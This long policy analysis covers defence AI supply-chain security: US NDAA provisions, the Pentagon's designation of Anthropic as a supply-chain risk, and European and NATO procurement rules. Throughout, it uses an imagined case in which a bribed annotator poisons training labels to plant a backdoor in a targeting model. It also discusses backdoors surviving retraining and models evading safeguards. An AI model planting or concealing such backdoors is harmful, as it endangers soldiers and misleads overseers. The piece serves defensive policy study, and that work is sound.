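The words "other agreement" seem broad enough to include deals like Anduril's. The section also lets the Secretary amend the DFARS or "take other similar action", so officials could impose the same duties on prototypes if they chose to.

The framework must, as far as feasible, extend existing schemes, including CMMC, and draw on security publications from NIST, the US standards institute. That should save time, since contractors and assessors already know those schemes. But CMMC mainly checks whether a contractor protects the government's data from theft. A company could pass and still ship the June update from the imagined case, in which a worker with a valid login poisoned the labels. An AI version of CMMC would need to check who can change training data and whether anyone else reviews the changes.

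The strictest requirements must protect AI about as well as the government protects its national security systems. AGORA's text gives priority to the most capable models that attackers are likely to want. That priority makes sense for the weights of a leading language model, which a foreign state might try to steal. A thief would have much less interest in a small vision model, but tampering with it could get soldiers killed. The section also requires security in proportion to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, which gives officials a reason to put targeting tools in a high tier regardless of their general ability.

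The Secretary must then weigh costs against benefits, and the section specifically includes slower AI development and deployment among the costs. Except for the top tier, it sets no minimum protection that officials must keep if they judge the delay too great. The requirements must also be narrowly tailored to each supplier's work, and the department must be able to compare competing requirements openly.

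The section also doesn't set a date for finishing the framework or the contract rules. The framework must contain an implementation plan with milestones, funding needs and measures of progress, but officials choose the milestones. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, the deadline by which the department had to give the congressional defence committees an update. The section doesn't require the department to publish the update, and a short letter saying that work was under way might have met the requirement.

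In *The NDAA*, a July commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) still described the framework as something to watch for and warned that Congress might have to be "dogged" in reviewing the June update. Until contracts include the framework's requirements, suppliers must follow older rules, such as CMMC for regulated data and Impact Levels for cloud hosting, and the terms of their own contracts. According to the Congressional Research Service, the same NDAA directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states. Such guidance binds a supplier only if a contract refers to it.

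### The model assessment team

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the department's chief digital and AI officer, to assess the models themselves. The team must write a standard method for assessing models already in use and guidelines for judging future ones. According to Basumallik and colleagues, the method must cover, among other things, performance, documentation of how the developer built the model, testing, compliance with ethical principles, and security under FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services.

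The documentation requirement could help with the lack of traceability that worried Khlaaf and colleagues. How much it helps will depend on what the team demands, because the law doesn't specify how far back the records must go. A list of the data sets and the firms that labelled them would be far more useful than a page naming the base model.

Unlike section 1513, this section sets deadlines. The department had to set up the team by 1 June 2026, and the team must finish its method by 1 June 2027. The department then has until 1 January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Models change much faster than this schedule. Maven, for example, had already switched language models by September 2026, more than a year before the assessments are due.

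A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. The definition also excludes systems used only for research, development or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies. The vehicle-marking tool would not qualify if only 300 analysts used it, even if artillery crews acted on its output. Basumallik and colleagues make a similar point about powerful systems that only a few people can use, and want Congress to ask how the department will assess them.

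The team must also set the level of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk", which the law does not define. A sensible reading would require a stricter assessment for a small targeting tool than for a popular travel assistant. Congress may learn which reading the team has chosen from the briefings that the department must give the defence committees within 30 days of each major milestone.

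### Proposals for the 2027 law

In May 2026 a House subcommittee proposed a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department, as part of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. Incidents would include near misses, as well as cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or performs much worse than it should. A vulnerability would be any weakness in a system or component that could materially affect a mission or cause unauthorised behaviour.

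A designated official would receive the reports, look for patterns and decide whether each problem needed a local, programme-level or department-wide response. A department-wide response would require a written plan for fixing the problem, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before operational use continued.

Suppose force A in the imagined case is American, and three of its units each notice that the vehicle-marking tool has missed a truck. Each unit might blame bad light. An official who saw all three reports could ask for the pictures, notice the same painted mark in each and have the June version withdrawn. The draft would help by providing for timely access to logs, system data and information about the model.

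The draft would let members of the armed forces, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors at any tier report in good faith through a protected process. Brown (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, an analysis from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that this protection is limited. The draft rules out punishment only "on the basis of that report alone", so a contractor might still fear losing work over the fault it had reported. The wording is also directed at retaliation by the department, so an annotator who reported a colleague would need other whistleblower laws for protection from their own employer.

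The same draft would create a framework for deploying new models on platforms that serve many parts of the department, such as GenAI.mil, with the aim of making them available within 30 days of public release. ChatGPT's security testing for GenAI.mil took months. The draft would still require adversarial testing and supply-chain risk assessments. The framework would save time partly by letting officials reuse earlier approvals, and would include a register of each model's versions and security status.

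Reusing approvals is reasonable for a cloud environment that has not changed, but much riskier for the model, because a new version has new weights and evidence about the old ones may not apply. The draft requires the framework to fit with the one under section 1513, but it could hardly specify how in any detail before that framework exists.

Another provision would require the department to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that helps plan operations or choose targets. The new policy would need procedures for rapidly fielding a system after a material change to its software, model or data, such as the switch of models in Maven. The draft lets the department decide how much retesting such a change requires.

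In October, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a separate bill on frontier models, the most capable commercial models. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply to companies that have AI deals with the department worth at least $100 million. They would have to disclose their security practices, who can access their model weights and training, and any suspected sabotage or unauthorised access. They would also have to report cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or acted autonomously without being asked.

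The bill sets much tighter deadlines than the House draft, which requires only "prompt" reports. Companies would have 72 hours from discovery to report a national security incident such as the theft of model weights. They would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour, starting when they discovered that it was material. A company could therefore delay the deadline by investigating slowly. Companies would also have to certify every 90 days that their earlier disclosures were still accurate and complete.

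Banks said adversaries were trying to "exploit any weak link", but the bill's $100 million threshold would exclude many of the weakest, such as small integrators and annotation firms. The Pentagon would mostly learn about a handful of very large companies, which probably have better security than most of their suppliers. The bill would still be useful if many military systems used the same company's model.

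### The text released in December

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, drawing on a bill the committee had reported in June and one the House had passed in July. Before the negotiated text could become law, both chambers had to pass the same wording and send it to the president. The House copy, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), still had a blank for its bill number. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had each released a version.

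The House copy includes a pilot of automated tools for managing the security of data in AI systems and a section on protecting weapon platforms from cyberattack. A section with the same title in the subcommittee's May draft would have added at least three weapon platforms to a trial of near real-time monitoring.

Provisions can change considerably before they become law. In May the subcommittee proposed a "budget review and certification" for military research, but by December the matching title was "budget review and guidance". The incident programme and the 30-day target were still proposals on 8 December, so the requirements suppliers eventually face may differ from the May wording.

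### Delay, cost and the value of a certificate

The history of CMMC suggests that the AI requirements could take years to reach contracts. CMMC began with a provision in the NDAA for fiscal year 2020, and the department finalised it only in the autumn of 2025. Many contractors were still unprepared then, according to Crowell & Moring. If the AI requirements took as long, they would start to appear in contracts around the end of 2031, by which time the department would probably have replaced every model it uses today.

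Building on CMMC should make the process shorter. Not rushing also has some merit, because research on poisoning changes quickly. The NSA's advice to dilute poisoned examples with clean data looked doubtful within five months. If a DFARS clause had required it, contractors might have spent years paying for a measure that barely worked. It might be better to require less controversial measures first, such as records of who changed the training data, and leave technical methods to guidance that officials can revise.

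Small firms object to the cost of assessments, much of which is the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, and so takes a larger share of a small company's income. If this cost drives small firms out of defence work, the remaining firms will supply more of the market, and a compromise at any one of them will reach more systems, even if the assessments make each firm safer.

Tailoring the rules could reduce this problem. An annotation firm might have to log changes and have a second person check a sample, but not meet the physical security standards required of a company that stores frontier model weights. Exempting small firms would be cheaper for them, but attackers would soon learn which firms were exempt.

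Critics of certification can also point out that a company with excellent paperwork may supply a poisoned product, as in the imagined case. This is a strong objection to treating a certificate as proof that a model is clean, but a weaker one to keeping records, because records help investigators once somebody finds a fault.

Tests on live systems can find faults that paperwork misses. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2026 law requires the Secretary to give Congress a certification before eliminating certain red teams, which attack the department's own systems to find weaknesses. Red teams are good at finding faults like those in the NGC2 prototype but are much less likely to find a hidden backdoor in a model.

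Brown objects to the House incident programme on broader grounds. She calls its definitions "incredibly broad" and notes that the draft does not make clear who must report. She also suggests companies may hesitate to show the department unfinished models if every weakness becomes reportable. That is plausible, and it would be a loss, since early versions are the easiest to fix. But a narrow definition could exclude useful reports. A missed truck looks trivial by itself, so a programme that accepted only proven attacks would never have received the three reports about the painted mark.

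### The pressure to deploy quickly

In a January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI strategy, Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues read this as an early sign of how the department may weigh costs and benefits, as section 1513 requires. In June a presidential memorandum gave the department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to update procurement so that they could rapidly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. That deadline fell about eight months before the assessment team must finish its method.

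Congress has also pushed for speed. The 2026 NDAA requires mandatory timelines for the officials who authorise cloud-hosted services. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA*, a one-page summary of the new bill, promotes faster acquisition and "reducing needless regulations". Defending her own bill, Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was moving towards deployment "without commonsense guardrails in place".

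There are reasonable arguments for approving models quickly. An old model can have known weaknesses that developers have fixed in a newer one, and slow approvals tempt staff to use unapproved tools. Having several vendors also makes it easier to stop using one. Ordinary tests seldom reveal a well-hidden backdoor, so testing a model for six months instead of one would add little protection against that danger.

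Haste does more damage to the checks that work, because a reviewer needs time to discover that any user can open every file or that a connector has permissions it doesn't need. Thirty days may be enough for a writing assistant on a platform with sound access controls. It is harder to defend for a model that helps choose targets, because testing one requires realistic images and someone who knows the right answers. The House draft limits the 30-day target to shared platforms, but these can also host military planning tools, so officials would need to distinguish between uses as well as platforms.

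### Allies who buy the same product

None of these rules clearly protects an allied customer. Section 1513 applies to AI that the US defence department acquires, and its stated purpose is to reduce risks to that department. If an ally buys the same tool directly from the company, its contract does not include the American clauses, so it cannot use them to demand the supplier's records or stop an update. NATO's agency bought Maven, so the alliance has whatever rights that agency negotiated.

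An ally that buys through the US government's Foreign Military Sales programme may be in a better position, because the department then signs the contract with the supplier and can include its usual clauses. Whether AI bought this way counts as "acquired by the Department" would depend on how officials write the rules.

Allies could still benefit indirectly. A company that improves its security for the Pentagon may find it cheaper to sell the improved product to everyone, and Crowell & Moring expect the requirements to influence the wider market. Allies would benefit most from measures that protect the whole company, such as tighter control over who can change the training data, and less if the company builds a separate American version with its own updates and checks.

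The more serious gap concerns warnings to allies. The incident programme in the House Armed Services Committee's draft would let an American official issue alerts "as appropriate", but would not require the official to alert allies. If A found the backdoor in August, B and C might go on using the June version while A repaired its own systems. The Senate bill would likewise send companies' reports to the Pentagon. Officials might have good reason to keep a report secret for a while, particularly if an enemy did not yet know they had found the backdoor.

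The same House draft encourages closer connections with allies. It would require a plan to modernise the department's most secret networks, including better data sharing with mission partners "as appropriate". The subcommittee also asked for a report on communications with Taiwan that would examine cybersecurity and supply-chain risks, so it considered a partner's exposure in at least one case.

An ally could close part of the gap by requiring the supplier, in its own contract, to report any incident in a component that the ally and the Pentagon both use. The supplier might refuse to report an incident covered by American secrecy rules. In that case, an agreement between the two governments would be more useful, provided it specified who must send the warning and how soon.

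## Excluding suppliers by ban or risk designation

A company whose security falls short under section 1513 can improve it and try again, but an excluded company usually can't, because the objection is to who it is or what it might do. Congress can exclude suppliers by law, as it did with Chinese AI developers in section 1532 of the same NDAA. The Pentagon can also designate a company a supply-chain risk. In 2026 it designated Anthropic, an American developer whose model it was already using on classified networks.

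### Who section 1532 excludes

Section 1532 prohibits the department from buying or using certain AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ban covers systems from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, and systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, says the ban also covers developers under unmitigated control or influence from those countries. It applies to companies on a US trade screening list or on the list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It can also apply to a developer that High Flyer supported or in which it indirectly owns 20 percent.

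Contractors may not use covered AI while performing a defence contract. Freshfields expects the department to make suppliers, including subcontractors, certify that they comply before they can win a contract. A false certificate could expose a company to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who knowingly submit false claims. Contractors therefore have to find out who developed their AI and who owns the developer.

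The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, or for military activities that support functions such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence, but saving money is not a listed ground. Without waivers, the department could not legally study the models its opponents use.

The tests Freshfields describes concern the AI's developer. A Chinese annotation firm that labelled images for an American vision model would apparently fall outside them, even though it could poison the model.

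### A Chinese model inside another product

Suppose the subcontractor in the earlier example retrained Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model, and delivered it inside a logistics product. The original Qwen is covered because Alibaba is a Chinese company. The retrained copy could still pose a security risk, since most of what it has learned comes from Alibaba and a backdoor can survive further training. The subcontractor might nonetheless argue that the copy is a new, American model and therefore not covered.

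It is less clear how the law would treat the copy. Freshfields reports that the ban extends to "successor AI" from DeepSeek and High Flyer affiliates, but warns that the scope of this term is uncertain. The term doesn't obviously cover an Alibaba model that an unrelated American company has altered. Officials would be sensible to treat the copy as covered, but they would still have to set a limit on what the ban covers. An American developer can also train its own model on text generated by a Chinese model, in which case the product contains no Chinese weights.

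The ban also depends on someone knowing what is in the product. Before an independent developer identified the Chinese base model in Cursor's Composer 2, a contractor using Composer 2 could have unknowingly signed a false certificate. The House chairs' proposed ban for all federal contract work would have the same problem.

### The precedent of Huawei and ZTE

Congress used the same approach in section 889 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019, which banned telecommunications equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Agencies had to stop buying the equipment in August 2019. A year later, they also had to stop signing contracts with companies that used it, even in work unrelated to the contract. Section 1532 seems narrower. Freshfields describes it as a ban on using covered AI in defence and intelligence contracts, so a contractor could apparently keep using a Chinese model in its civilian business.

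Removing equipment already in use took a separate law and much more money. In 2020 Congress created a $1.9 billion programme to reimburse mostly small, rural phone companies for replacing their Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Federal Communications Commission, which runs the programme, found that the approved work would cost about $5 billion, so the programme could at first cover only about 40 percent of each company's costs. Congress provided the remaining $3 billion in December 2024, more than six years after it passed section 889.

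An AI model should be faster to remove than equipment on a mast, because nobody has to climb up to replace it. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, a period that ended in early September 2026, and Michael said that month that the work was nearly done. The department knew it was using Claude, but it would have to find an unlabelled copy of Qwen inside a subcontractor's product before it could remove it.

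### Two laws for designating a supply-chain risk

Two laws let the Pentagon exclude a particular company without waiting for Congress. Both require the Secretary to determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws define supply-chain risk differently, and much of the Anthropic case depends on that difference.

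| | Section 3252 of title 10 | Section 4713 of title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | NDAA for fiscal year 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
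| What the law protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Whom the Secretary must notify | Congressional committees, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | The supplier, beforehand unless the need is urgent |
| Where a company can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington |

According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the 2018 law is "rarely used" and the department could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement.

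### The dispute over Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for them but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine selects and kills people without a human decision. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California notes in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the department granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with these restrictions in place. The department identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026.

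In autumn 2025 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI makes possible. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract.

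Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. He said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on both laws. On 4 March Michael, who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said he thought they were "very close".

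Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation on 26 March, and the government appealed. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought a financial loss to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military AI procurement during a war.

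### The arguments on each side

The government argued that a supplier's restrictions could stop an operation. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and government users had run into such refusals more than once, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which he took as a sign that the company might make its software stop working. Media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

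A commander can't safely plan around a tool that may refuse halfway through a mission. Military officers also answer to elected leaders, who have good reason not to let a company decide which lawful operations may go ahead. The government's lawyers later put more weight on the risk from future versions of Claude. They argued that even if Anthropic could not alter an installed model, it trains every replacement and could poison one. This was a reasonable technical point because tests are poor at detecting a well-hidden backdoor.

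Anthropic argued that Congress had written these laws to stop hostile states and saboteurs, not an American company that had stated its terms openly. It presented evidence, which the government did not rebut in California, that it could not see the department's prompts or alter or shut down a deployed model. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the two prohibitions, which existed only in the contract. The department and its cloud providers tested each new version before use, and the department decided when to install it.

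Anthropic also disputed the incidents. One set of refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation the executive had asked about. He had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic argued that the designation punished it for its public statements about AI safety, and that the department should have let it respond first.

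### Two courts, two definitions

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August and set aside the section 3252 designation. She held that the law is aimed at covert acts, and that a company does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or insisting on contract terms. The department had also skipped required steps. It had not discussed less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence.

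Lin also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it due process. The government conceded that no law supported Hegseth's order for contractors to stop all business with the company. Anthropic lost one claim, that the president had exceeded his powers. Lin noted that the department remained free to choose another AI supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "any person" includes an American company and that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. He wrote that the test was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department could not be expected to keep using an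 old version forever.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's decision to make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It found that any failure to give advance notice was harmless because Anthropic later responded and did not change Hegseth's mind. On free speech, it held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not to punish it for its opinions.

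Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, and read the word as covering only deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The courts applied different laws, so their rulings conflict less over the definition of a risk than the outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The courts disagree mainly about why the government acted. From largely the same events, Lin concluded that the government was retaliating for criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority saw a failed contract negotiation.

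Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later, 17 former national security officials from Republican and Democratic administrations filed a brief supporting the request. They included Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and former national security advisers Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan.

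Vincent reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) that the former officials called the designation a pretext because the department had announced the penalty before producing any formal justification. They also warned that the ruling would let any administration punish a company it disfavoured. Their experience makes them useful sources on how officials have used such powers, but several held senior posts under the president's political opponents.

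As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected it to do so, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The section 4713 designation stands until a court rules otherwise.

### What exclusion does about a hidden compromise

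The best argument for a ban like section 1532 is that it works without anyone having to find a backdoor. Tests and scanners may miss one, but a backdoor in DeepSeek's weights cannot hurt a force that never installs a DeepSeek model. China's government can pressure a Chinese developer in ways an American customer may never learn about, so a buyer can reasonably prefer another supplier without proof of sabotage.

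A ban protects much less against attackers outside the supplier. SolarWinds and Viasat are American companies, and Russian intelligence services used both to reach their customers. A poisoned web page can end up in any developer's training data. The bribed worker in the imagined case could have worked for an American annotation firm.

Excluding Anthropic did even less about hidden compromise. Lin found no evidence that the company had sabotaged Claude or was likely to, and the government conceded in her court that Claude was no riskier as a technology than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, whose developers also train each new version and could hide something in it. Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is a reason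 to be careful with every supplier, but it doesn't help the Pentagon choose between them.

The narrow scope of the section 3252 designation also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, an account on the law firm Wiley Rein's website, government lawyers told Lin's court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. A saboteur could do a lot of damage by hiding flaws in that software. The lawyers added that the department could still forbid this use by other means.

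The exclusion made more sense as protection against a supplier that might refuse to help. Ukraine's F-16s showed how much an army can depend on continued outside support. But the department could have dealt with most of this risk by ending its own contracts, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. Claude's use inside other contractors' products was harder to address. The government argued that ordinary procurement powers would not cover that use, but Lin answered that existing rules on subcontractors seemed to provide a way to restrict it and that the record did not explain why they were inadequate.

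### What exclusion costs

Excluding a supplier leaves the remaining ones with more customers. In the earlier example of four suppliers with eight members each, banning two would leave each remaining supplier with 16 members. At the same 5 percent yearly risk per supplier, the chance of compromise reaching at least half the alliance would rise from 1.4 percent to almost 10 percent (1 − 0.95²).

The ban could still be worthwhile if the two banned suppliers were much more dangerous than the others. It would lower the average number of members hit as long as their yearly risk was above 5 percent. But it would reduce the chance of losing half the alliance only if each had a yearly risk of about 25 percent or more, roughly five times that of the remaining two. Some people would put a Chinese developer's risk that high for an army facing China. That figure is much harder to defend for a company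 the Pentagon had just spent 18 months vetting.

Exclusion can also leave a force without a good replacement. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in October that the Pentagon was still struggling to remove Claude and that it was unclear whether it had found an adequate substitute. The news reports they cite for the difficulty of removal date from March, so Michael's September account is the better guide to progress, though he was defending his own decision. Toh and Mullins also argue that the military mostly rents its AI, so changing companies leaves it just as dependent. They want the government to rebuild its own capacity to develop and oversee the most important parts, and to accept the initial cost.

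Amodei's warning that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare was safety information, whether or not he had the right to enforce it. A less visible effect of excluding suppliers may be that other developers keep such doubts from their customers. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for commercial companies that want to work with the military. Some might decide that the business isn't worth the risk. Anthropic estimated, in evidence the government did not rebut, that the measures Lin blocked would have cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

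### Allies who use the excluded product

Neither section 1532 nor a designation binds an allied government. NATO's version of Maven can run any model, so an ally could keep using one that the Pentagon had excluded. But the system's integrator might drop the model for every customer to avoid maintaining two versions. The ally would then have to test and authorise a replacement because of an American dispute it had no say in.

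If the ally keeps the model, the ban may not protect American forces from its mistakes. An allied headquarters could use Qwen to summarise intelligence and send the summary to an American headquarters. Section 1532 restricts the AI that the department buys or uses, so it may not cover a document that an ally produced with AI. If a backdoor made Qwen leave certain units out of the summary, it would mislead American officers even if they had never installed a Chinese model.

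Allied suppliers could also be excluded. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, "any person" would include a European developer such as Mistral, and openly stated limits on military use could be enough to exclude a supplier if the Pentagon thought those limits might interfere with its operations.

Allies need to know why the Pentagon has designated a product a supply-chain risk before they decide what to do, because the label now covers both backdoors and contract disputes. If the Pentagon has found a backdoor, an ally should stop using the product that day. If the reason is a contract dispute, the ally may have nothing to fix, and a rushed replacement could introduce new vulnerabilities.

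## Procurement rules in Europe and across NATO

An ally that wants to know what is inside a product has to write its own requirements or find them in European or NATO rules, because American contract clauses protect only the Pentagon. Most of the European and NATO rules were written for ordinary software, and few require anyone to warn another country.

### Proposals for the German armed forces

In 2021, experts from the German defence ministry and industry published recommendations for securing the supply chains of military IT. According to Paulus, political and military leaders had not followed up on them by November 2025. Procurement and IT staff usually decided case by case which software to buy and how to manage it.

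Paulus wants the ministry and the armed forces (the Bundeswehr) to decide first how much protection each use needs. Software for the battlefield or for classified information needs more protection than an office program. She doesn't want them to minimise risk regardless of the delay, because a very safe product is useless if it arrives too late. Under her scheme, the vehicle-marking tool would get strict checks even if only a few analysts used it.

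She also wants one office to be accountable for the Bundeswehr's software. Eight organisations and every unit's IT staff currently share that responsibility. She would put the chief information security officer in charge, because that officer can already give orders on information security to the whole force. The Dutch defence ministry has a central office that buys IT and manages software for as long as it is in use.

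Paulus proposes six requirements for suppliers:

1. Develop software securely. This includes fixing known, exploitable vulnerabilities in components, using programming languages that prevent common memory errors, protecting the build process and signing code.
2. Use red teaming to look for weaknesses in their systems, and ask the companies they depend on to follow suit.
3. Provide a bill of materials, which should eventually cover every level of dependency.
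4. Say, in a machine-readable format, whether an attacker could exploit known vulnerabilities in the product.
5. Check throughout the product's life that somebody still maintains its free-software components, and replace or maintain any that developers have abandoned.
6. Say, also in a machine-readable format, whether the product itself still receives maintenance.

These are sensible requirements for software, but the June update from the imagined case could meet all six. Its backdoor was not a known vulnerability, and a software bill of materials does not have to name the firm that labelled the pictures. Red teaming is the most likely to help, if the testers considered what a bribed annotator could do. A version of the list for AI would also have to cover training data and the people who label it.

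Model contract language, which needs no new law, is the easiest way to impose the requirements. But negotiators can leave it out of the final contract, so Paulus considers minimum procurement requirements more reliable.

At the time of Paulus's study, the Bundeswehr could sue over defective software mainly for breach of contract, intentional wrongdoing or gross negligence. German product liability law did not cover software, and a 2024 EU directive lets only natural persons claim damages. Paulus suggests that Germany extend that right to organisations when it writes the directive into national law, which would let the Bundeswehr claim. Liability would give suppliers a reason to be careful, but a small annotation firm could not pay damages for the loss of a battalion.

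She is more cautious about conformity assessment, in which the supplier or an outside assessor certifies compliance with a standard. Such schemes are expensive, and frequent updates soon make a product's certificate outdated. If Germany wants one anyway, she recommends assessing the supplier's processes instead of each product, and requiring outside assessors at the highest level. Her argument applies even more strongly to a model that changes every month.

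Little of this was in place in November 2025. The Bundeswehr reliably collected and shared information about vulnerabilities, but it had no full inventory of its software, and suppliers usually didn't give it a list of components. According to Paulus, a team at its cybersecurity centre already examined the code of selected products. The Bundeswehr also had a classified framework for software development, so it may demand more of suppliers than outsiders can see. It is unclear whether Germany has since adopted any of her other proposals.

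### What European Union law covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, which include software and devices. Most of its duties for manufacturers start in 2027. Article 2 excludes products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and those designed specifically to process classified information. The EU encourages member states to protect excluded products at least as well, but doesn't require it. Member states may also set additional requirements, consistent with EU law, for products that their armed forces buy or use.

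A civilian product therefore remains covered when an army buys it unchanged. The word "modified" matters for AI because integrators often retrain civilian models. If an integrator retrains a civilian vision model only for an army, the retrained model seems to fall outside the act, even though most of what it has learned comes from the civilian version. The original developer may have to fix a vulnerability in its own product, but the act would not oblige the integrator to apply the fix to the army's copy.

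The EU's 2024 AI Act does not apply to AI systems sold or used, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It still covers systems sold for both military and civilian purposes.

| Product | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian AI system that an army uses unchanged, only for military work | Covers the product | Does not cover the army's use |
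| Civilian model that an integrator retrains only for an army | Apparently does not cover the retrained product | Does not cover the retrained system |
| One AI system sold to both armies and civilian customers | Covers the product | Covers the system |

The AI Act also requires developers who sell general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the training content. An army that uses one of these models might learn from the summary which kinds of websites the developer used, but the summary would be unlikely to reveal 250 poisoned pages.

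### British rules for AI and for suppliers

Britain has separate defence rules for AI and for suppliers' cybersecurity. The AI rules are in the UK MOD's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive that AGORA classes as applying mainly to government rather than companies. It affects suppliers through the officials who buy from them. According to Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, suppliers must show that they are competent and provide assurance about their AI products, including where the data came from. This data requirement is the most relevant to poisoning, and the German proposals do not include it.

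Each major organisation in the UK Ministry of Defence has appointed a senior officer to oversee compliance, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*. The ministry's guidance for industry recommends "system cards", which record a system's risks and the environment it runs in. Burges Salmon points out that suppliers therefore need evidence about the whole system, not just the model's test scores. The guidance treats assurance as a repeating cycle, which suits products like Maven whose models change.

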